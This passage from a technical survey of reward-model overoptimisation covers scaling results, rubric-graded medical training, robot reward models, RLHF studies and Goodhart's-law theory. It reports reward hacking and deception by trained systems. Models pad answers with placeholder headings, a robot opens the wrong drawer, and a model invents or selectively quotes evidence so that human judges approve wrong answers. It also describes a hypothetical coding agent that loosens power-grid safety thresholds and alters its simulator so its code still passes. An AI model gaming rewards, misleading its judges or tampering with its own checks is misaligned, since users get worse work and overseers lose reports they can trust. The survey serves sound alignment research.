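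If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by 11.8%, and going on to a million would add another 9.5%. These percentages are only a guide because the fitted line also has an intercept, but the intercept doesn't affect the ratio of one increase to another. On the fitted curve, the step from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by 88% as much as the step from 1,000 to 10,000 did. About a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the last tenfold increase, from 30,000 to 300,000.

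The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The larger datasets were therefore also more varied, and collecting ten times as many comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

Under the formula, a tenfold increase in M adds 2.3 to log M, so it supports a KL budget about 2.3 nats larger, or roughly ten times as many draws in best-of-n. If K is already the smaller of the two quantities, extra comparisons do not raise the ceiling.

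### Medical questions graded by rubric

The same pattern appears with a newer kind of reward. For questions with no single correct answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions, with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark, and the stronger judge's grades served as the gold score.

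On the medical questions, the gold score of a model with 8 billion parameters peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 points to 44, so the final gold score was about 28%. Users would have lost only about 3 points by getting the final model instead of the best one, but a developer who trusted the proxy score would have believed that the answers met more than twice as many criteria as they did.

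Losses on the science questions were much larger, and the pattern held for smaller models. The table gives each model's best gold score and its average gold score late in training.

| Model size | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

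Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. On the science questions, every answer ran to the maximum length. GPT-4o mini gave credit for criteria that these answers did not meet and rarely made the opposite mistake. Both judges used the same rubrics, so the gap reflects errors in judging and would not show whether the rubrics left out anything important.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by hiding a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no shortcut earned credit every time. For the largest model, hiding about half the criteria raised the gold score late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science. The peak scores barely changed, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were hidden.

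### Robots that open the wrong drawer

True performance can also rise while one kind of error becomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images of each attempt. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which the robot opened a different drawer and failed rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator's own record of task completion served as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

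Robometer looked reliable beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. It scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

The reweighting formula explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more likely if its average score is higher than the average of the outcomes it can replace. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts, so training replaced unproductive attempts with both.

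The success rate alone doesn't show whether the training did net harm, because that also depends on how harmful it is to open the wrong drawer. If opening the wrong drawer is no worse than opening nothing, a 10-point rise in success is a clear benefit. If it does about as much harm as a success does good, the rise in wrong openings cancels out the rise in successes.

The effect was larger in a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. In one arrangement, Robometer scored stacks of the decoy higher than correct stacks, and training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it scored correct stacks higher, and training eliminated the error. Luo and colleagues had predicted all three results from the untrained robot's scores.

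Luo and colleagues' drawer results carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion. The true success rate fell only under strong optimisation, in simulated runs where the policy concentrated on the few highest-scoring behaviours. They also found a fix for use in simulation, which was to move every object the instruction did not mention back to its original place in the images before scoring an attempt, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 1.9 points.

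### How far a gold model can stand in for people

In the robot study, the simulator provided the true outcome. Studies of written answers usually have only another model's scores to measure against, and those scores can overstate or understate the divergence.

A gold model can miss harm when it shares the proxy's mistakes. If both overrate long answers, both scores rise as answers get longer, and the experiment records an improvement. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. But the gold model is also a network of limited size. A proxy built the same way may imitate it more easily than it could imitate people, so the experiment may underestimate the divergence.

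The gold model may also exaggerate the harm, because optimised policies produce unusual outputs that it may misjudge too. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in their stronger judge would shift the whole gold curve without making it turn down. They accept that a bias that changed with the policy could bend the curve, so they also examined the answers and the individual criteria.

A reward model that perfectly reproduced annotators' choices would still diverge from the true objective, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues call this a separate source of overoptimisation and say the main limitation of their experiment is that it leaves this source out. Only studies that check human judgements against a reliable record of what is correct can measure it.

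### Experiments with human judges

The rise and fall first appeared in a study with human judges, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Researchers trained a series of policies with increasing optimisation against the same reward model, and paid labellers compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries. The labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

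The decline was avoidable, and the same project shows how much people can gain from a reward model when developers stop optimising in time. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with the reward model to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only on written examples, to the reference summaries 43% of the time.

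*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that replaces annotators with language models, directly compares human and simulated preferences. With human preferences, win rates rose and then fell as the reward model's score increased. Simulated annotators reproduced this pattern only when they were inconsistent, as people are, and the decline was strongest with 13 different simulated annotators and random label errors. Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with noise-free labels, so inconsistency isn't required, but the AlpacaFarm result suggests that a single, perfectly consistent gold model can understate the problem.

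Those studies take people's preferences as the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead tested whether people's judgements were right. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct. Training barely changed the share of correct outputs, but the judges approved more outputs after it. The table also shows how often judges approved an incorrect output, counting only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

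| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the judges wrote. A gold model that matched these judges would have scored the change as an improvement.

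How far this result applies to ordinary training is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer language model that could process them, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the original cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance.

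In a response printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in training software and that real annotators often lack the time to check a long source. That fairly describes some annotation work, but a model that isn't given the evidence has little to learn except persuasion. The story results are best read as measuring what happens to human judges when the reward can't detect correctness, and they probably overstate the effect a well-built training process would have on those judges.

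The programming result is harder to attribute to truncation, which affected only about a third of the programming problems. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the tests with human judges.

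## Which imperfect proxies are harmful to optimise, and which are safe?

A constant error in a reward model is harmless, but overestimating one rare kind of output may be harmful. Several groups have looked for general conditions that determine which errors are harmful. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about the system, the error and the amount of optimisation.

### Proxies that can never mislead

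Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set the strictest standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if switching from one policy to another never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, and hackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy can still give two policies the same score when their true rewards differ.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because whenever one set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, it is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

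That result assumes the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward.

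The same argument works for almost any proxy. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. They must share a best policy and a worst policy, and we can rescale both rewards so that the worst earns 0 and the best earns 1. Now suppose another policy earns 0.4 on one reward and 0.6 on the other. A policy that tosses a coin at the start, then follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, earns 0.5 on both on average. Switching to it raises one reward and lowers the other, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. Every policy must therefore earn the same on both rescaled rewards, so the proxy is a rescaled version of the true reward.

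Skalse and colleagues extend this result to policies that randomise separately at each step, and to any set of policies with "volume", meaning that it includes some policy together with every slight change to its probabilities. The result also holds among policies that nearly maximise the proxy, because that set has volume too.

Unhackable proxies do exist when the choice is among a finite list of policies, such as a few finished models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when each is described by how often it takes each action in each situation. If they do, every reward ranks them in the same order, ranks them in reverse or ties them all, so a proxy cannot ignore some differences between them without ignoring all of them.

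However, the fact that a proxy is hackable is a weak reason for alarm. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either one. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues note, for example, that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, and they accept that their definition may be too strict.

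*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that Laidlaw and colleagues' test, which requires net harm, is looser than the strict definition. The test applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. The reward model in the tax example is hackable by the strict definition but passes the looser test.

### Why true reward can turn down

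In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically when optimisation reaches a pair of policies that the proxy misorders. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation, so a reward function defines a direction, and policies further along it earn more. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that never randomise.

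With two situations and two actions in each, the polytope is a flat shape with up to four corners. In this example, the starting policy is at (0, 0), where the first coordinate is the distance east and the second is the distance north. The northern edge runs from (4, 2) to (−4, 6), and the other two corners are at (4, −2) and (−4, −2). The proxy points due north, so a policy's proxy score is its distance north. The true reward points north-east and equals the distance east plus the distance north.

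| Position | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Where the path meets the fence (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Western end of the fence (−4, 6) | 6 | 2 |
| Eastern end of the fence (4, 2) | 2 | 6 |

Optimisation first moves due north, and both rewards rise to 4. At the fence, the only way to get further north is to slide north-west, two steps west for each step north. The proxy then rises to 6 while the true reward falls to 2. At the fence, no moves that improve both rewards remain, though the proxy is no more wrong there than it was at the start. The final policy still beats the starting policy, so there is no net harm, but the shortfall is 4.

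With more dimensions, the path can meet many faces and change direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if optimisation always takes the steepest route, the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks along the way. The path therefore runs closer to perpendicular to the proxy on later faces, where the true reward is more likely to fall.

To measure how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward, one team simulated grid mazes, a walk beside a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated environments. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random and built ten proxies at increasing distances from it. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, under which almost any proxy that differs from the true reward is hackable, because optimisation often follows a path that avoids a decline. The percentage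 depends on the environments and proxies the team chose, so it does not predict the rate for language models. Even when true reward never falls, it can end far below the best achievable level.

A smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a drop in true reward less likely, but even a small angle can allow a severe loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that receives a large reward M at its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives M/20 at an intermediate step, the system gets a higher average reward by staying at that step forever. It then never reaches the final goal, although the proxy reward there is 20 times as large.

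### Stopping before the fall

In the field, the slope of the fence decides whether to continue. Suppose the fence climbs at an angle φ, so that each unit of distance along it raises the proxy by sin φ. If the true reward points θ away from the proxy, on the side opposite the direction of travel, it changes by sin(φ − θ) per unit of distance. This is negative when φ is less than θ. A developer who knows only that the angle is at most θ can therefore rule out a fall by stopping when

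proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ.

The right-hand side also includes the length of the proxy's reward vector, which is 1 here. The fence climbs at about 27 degrees, so the proxy gains 0.45 per unit of distance along it. That is below the threshold of 0.71 for θ at 45 degrees, so the rule stops the path at the fence, where the true reward is 4. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule works in any number of dimensions. On a path of steepest ascent, it also picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward.

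This protection loses reward because the rule stops early enough to prevent a drop under every true reward within the permitted angle. If people's preferences pointed north-west instead of north-east, sliding along the fence would raise true reward from 4 to 10, but the rule would still stop at 4. In the team's experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

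The rule also fails if the assumed angle is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from what is known about how the proxy was learned. Estimating it from a sample of ordinary outputs could be badly misleading, because the angle doesn't depend on how often the reference policy produces each output. In the three-output example, score and true value are strongly correlated under the reference policy. But if each kind of output counts equally, the angle between the two rewards is about 142 degrees, so they point in largely opposite directions.

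### Strong, weak and benign forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, replace the angle with a probability distribution. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error, and study how G changes among outputs as M increases. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, further optimisation stops helping, while in the strong form it does harm.

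When a reward model's error is independent of the true value, the error's tail, or how quickly large errors become rare, determines the outcome of optimisation. Suppose the true value of outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reward model has exponential errors, whose probability density falls by the same factor with each equal increase in size. The other has power-law errors of at least 0.1, with probability density proportional to ξ^(−3.5), where ξ is the error, so very large errors are much more common. Both errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, and both scores have a correlation of 0.89 with true value. The table shows the expected true value of an output with a given score.

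| Score | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An output with score m and true value g has an error of m − g. If errors are exponential with decay rate λ, the probability of each g given m is proportional to exp(λg) once m exceeds 1. This expression doesn't contain m, so raising the score further doesn't change the distribution of true values. With power-law errors, the probability is proportional to (m − g)^(−3.5). An output that scores 2 is then 11 times as likely to have a true value of 1 as a true value of 0. At a score of 100, a true value of 1 is only 4% more likely than 0, and the expected true value is almost back to 0.5, the average for unselected outputs.

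Modest optimisation is enough to reach the decline. Under the power law, about one output in 730 scores above 2, so best-of-n with n in the high hundreds would often return such an output. Because the correlations are identical, they can't be used to predict the decline.

If the error is independent of true value, selecting high scores can't push expected true value below its starting level, even when the error follows a power law. This is because a better output always has at least as good a chance of passing any score threshold as a worse one. Selection can still wipe out the whole gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal has a sufficiently thicker tail than the error, the proxy remains an excellent guide even at the extremes.

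Optimising a proxy can do net harm when its error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a thicker tail for worse outputs. Selecting for higher scores then increasingly picks terrible outputs, and expected true value falls without limit. The error's average and variance would not reveal this danger, even if calculated separately for good and bad outputs.

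They also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations change a user's preferences. Across randomly drawn versions of the system, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. But among 100,000 versions, the one that scores highest on the measure gives a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The simulation is very simple, but it shows how a system that changes its users can produce large errors that are not independent of the goal.

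Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study dependence more directly and add a benign form, in which the correlation between measure and goal fades among the top scores but the goal keeps improving. This happens when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. If a and b are the variances of goal and error and c is their covariance, then for large m,

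expected goal among outputs scoring above m ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The fraction is positive whenever the goal's variance, a, exceeds the error's variance, b. In that case, dependence between the goal and the error affects how fast the goal improves, but not whether it improves. If b is larger than a and the covariance between goal and error, c, is below −a, the fraction is negative and optimising the measure makes the goal worse. But a + c is the covariance between the goal and the measure, so when the goal and error are normally distributed, a developer could see the problem before optimising.

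Optimising a proxy can be harmful when its error has a heavy tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the goal is exponentially distributed, and the error follows a power law and is largest when the goal is small. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal among the top scores falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what independent errors would suggest, because of the way this example links large errors to small goals.

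The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" for cases where it stays below some level short of its maximum. The power-law column above is therefore strong in the 2024 paper and weak in the 2025 one, though the results do not conflict.

### The possible shapes of a best-of-n curve

Since best-of-n depends only on how outputs rank, we can plot true value against each output's score percentile. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive four possible curves for expected true value as n grows:

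- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It falls throughout.

They describe reward hacking as inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their theorem also permits a curve where true value only rises with the score. Of the two error distributions above, exponential errors make true value rise and then level off, so best-of-n keeps improving towards a limit. True value rises and then falls when the errors follow a power law.

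The theorem is also too broad, because it claims that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose true value is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is 0.40 at n = 1, rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and rises again to 0.99 at n = 5,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The four shapes do cover every case in which true value changes direction at most once as the percentile rises, as in the three-output example.

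The distinction matters for Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, which searches for the single best setting. It can tune either n or a softer form of best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked. In one test, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a prompt. From about n = 50 onwards, the tuned soft version had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

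HedgeTune needs true rewards for a sample of outputs. It can find a peak near n = 1,000 only if that sample includes outputs from roughly the top 0.1% of proxy scores, because best-of-n would return those outputs. If the true reward peaks at several values of n, the search may settle on the wrong peak.

### When the starting point is already good

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when optimising a proxy that ignores some valued features makes things worse. The model, taken from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, assumes that resources are limited, that every feature requires some of them, and that the proxy is fully optimised. Under these assumptions, every ignored feature falls to its lowest possible level.

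Whether this is harmful depends on two conditions:

- Minimal Balance holds if every best achievable state has at least one ignored feature above its lowest level. Optimising the proxy then always leaves a shortfall.
- Actual Balance holds if the current state has an ignored feature above its lowest level, and every achievable state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the current one. Optimising the proxy then ends in net harm.

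In Neth's example, welfare is the sum of happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Welfare reaches its maximum of 6.64 when x and y are both 3.32. Optimising a proxy that measures only happiness leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. For someone who starts with 2 of each, welfare rises from 4 to 4.25, which is a slight gain but still short of the maximum. For someone who starts with 3 of each, welfare falls from 6 to 4.25. Whether optimising this proxy causes net harm therefore depends on the starting point.

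Neth offers these conditions as a replacement for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, Compactness. Compactness implies harm only if an ignored feature can fall far enough, and it excludes any measure of welfare that has a lowest possible value. Neth's conditions avoid both problems, but like Compactness they describe only the end of optimisation, not when the decline begins.

Neth also considers the simple rule of optimising until welfare starts to fall. Unlike Karwowski and colleagues' rule, this requires no bound on the proxy's error, but it requires people to notice the decline in time and to know that the system caused it. That is difficult when harm is delayed or other events also affect welfare.

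### Catastrophe in large outcome spaces

The most pessimistic result, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), concerns a highly capable system that fully optimises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent manages a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

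They compare the system with a policy that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Such a policy achieves little but is too incompetent to do much damage. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold that is no higher than this baseline, so a catastrophe is a severe form of net harm.

Their theorem gives the minimum information about people's preferences that a reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

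information in bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises above the value of optimising an arbitrary reward. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable, so the reward has to cover a long list of safe outcomes instead of just one.

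Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary reward yields about 0.01, which makes D about 2.3 bits. The reward then needs at least 2,300 bits if p is one in a thousand, and at least 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. A single comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, although a reward model can also get information about people's preferences from its pretraining text. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured for a real system.

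The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another, but real reward models generalise between similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, where p becomes the probability of reaching a group. They argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable under the same circumstances. If a group instead contains many outcomes achievable under different circumstances, the chance of reaching at least one can be much higher, and the reward needs far less information.

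Their other main result reconciles their pessimism with experiments in which optimisation helps at first. They prove that if some uninformed policies are better than others, optimising even a reward with very little information can beat the harmless baseline, as long as the optimisation pressure is low enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a suitable reward and level of pressure exist, but it doesn't identify either for a particular system.

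A proof that harmful proxies exist also doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that catastrophic proxies can pass a wide class of alignment tests, and notes that estimating their likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Knowing that machine learning tends to favour simple functions isn't enough to determine that distribution, because a function can be simple in one formal language and complicated in another.

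## Does keeping the model close to its starting behaviour prevent the loss?

Developers usually guard against reward model errors with a KL penalty. They often train the reward model on comparisons of the reference policy's outputs, so its scores should be most reliable for outputs that this policy often produces. In the three-output example, the flawed outputs stay rare under a strong penalty but dominate under a weak one.

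Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out exactly how far the score can rise under the penalty. For the best penalised policy, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals the score divided by τ, minus a constant. Its average under π is KL(π ‖ π₀), and its average under π₀ is −KL(π₀ ‖ π). Subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant and gives

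rise in average score = τ × [ KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π) ].

At τ = 0.5 in the example, the two divergences are 1.20 and 0.51 nats, so the score rises by 0.85. True value falls by 0.13, but this cannot be seen from the formula. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the gap between training on a faulty reward and training on an accurate one can grow exponentially as the errors get larger or τ gets smaller.

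### Heavy-tailed errors

Some errors in the reward model can be exploited however strong the KL penalty is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards with a heavy tail, meaning that very high scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. They prove that with such rewards, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model.

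Suppose the chance that an output of the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the reference policy, except that it raises this chance to c/t. The extra outputs each score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average score. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / (1/t³) ) = (c/t) × log(c × t²).

The logarithm grows slowly while c/t shrinks quickly, so choosing a higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper.

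| Gain in average score, c | Threshold, t | Share of outputs above t | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.00005 |

If true value lies between 0 and 1, the policy in the last row can change expected true value by at most one millionth, because it changes only one output in a million. The developer would see the average score rise by 1,000 but users would notice no difference, so there is a shortfall without net harm. The reweighting formula doesn't apply here, because its normalising constant Z is infinite for a heavy-tailed score and the penalised objective has no maximum at any τ.

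The trick fails when the tail is light. If the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), raising it to c/t increases the average score by about c but adds about (c/t) × t = c nats of KL divergence. A gain of 10 therefore requires about 10 nats at any high threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the best penalised policy's expected true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

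Their theorem shows that these high-scoring, low-divergence policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With an ordinary KL penalty, they expect that the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow. They are more worried about systems that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then raise its score by making its few exploitative outputs more extreme.

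To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 passages written by a chat model, and the scores were close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. Its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token strings with very high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would move the model 13.35 nats from its starting behaviour, and this would raise the average score by only about 0.026. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail, but it found no string that would raise the average score much while keeping the model close to its starting behaviour.

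The penalty can be insufficient even when the reward model's errors have light tails. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall with ordinary reward models, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true value. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of true value, but only outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. The highest scores then go mostly to these middling outputs, so further optimisation eventually stops raising expected true value.

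### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* replaces assumptions about tails with a single number, the correlation r between proxy and true reward. The correlation covers the situations that the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes there, weighted by how often they occur. Outside that range, the two rewards may differ by any amount. The method also replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

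χ² = sum over y of (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y).

If we measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ].

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average remainder by at most the remainder's standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

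In the three-output example r is 0.87, and the bound comes out close to the actual change in true value.

| τ | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 1.4 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 39.8 | −0.14 | −0.13 |

Between the last two rows, the KL divergence rises by 1 nat, while χ² rises almost thirtyfold. Flawed outputs are about 200 times as common at τ = 0.5 as under the reference policy, and χ² grows with this ratio, whereas KL divergence grows only with its logarithm.

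A chi-squared penalty also produces a different policy. If the developer maximises the average score minus (λ/2) × χ², an extra sliver of probability on output y is worth s(y) − λ(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1). Setting this equal for every output in use gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (s(y) − c)/λ),

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's weight now rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. At the best setting in the example, λ = 0.102, 97% of outputs are good and 3% are flawed, for an expected true value of 0.91. The best that the KL penalty achieves is 0.20. The example flatters the chi-squared rule, because the overrated outputs are very rare and the good ones fairly common. With a weak enough penalty, flawed outputs take over under this rule too.

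### Why the states visited matter

For a system that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states the system reaches as well as to the action it chooses in each one, because small changes in action can add up. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance at each step of entering a bad state that it can't leave, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The policies differ by only 0.004 nats per step, but after 100 steps the chance of being in the bad state is 87% instead of 63%. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each decision stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, yet left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

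Penalising only changes in a system's actions provably cannot guarantee an improvement for every system and proxy. This holds for a broad class of penalties that includes KL and χ² divergence. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, penalising changes in actions alone is equivalent to also penalising changes in the situations the system encounters, because the system doesn't influence which prompt it receives.

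The experiments used five simulated tasks, and the table shows the true reward on each, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
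| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did net harm on every task, and the chi-squared penalty prevented this on all of them. How far the penalised policies fell short of policies trained on the true reward varied widely. They achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave for insulin dosing, but 11% for pandemic restrictions. These figures are a best case, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer normally can't observe the true reward.

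### Training against the worst plausible reward

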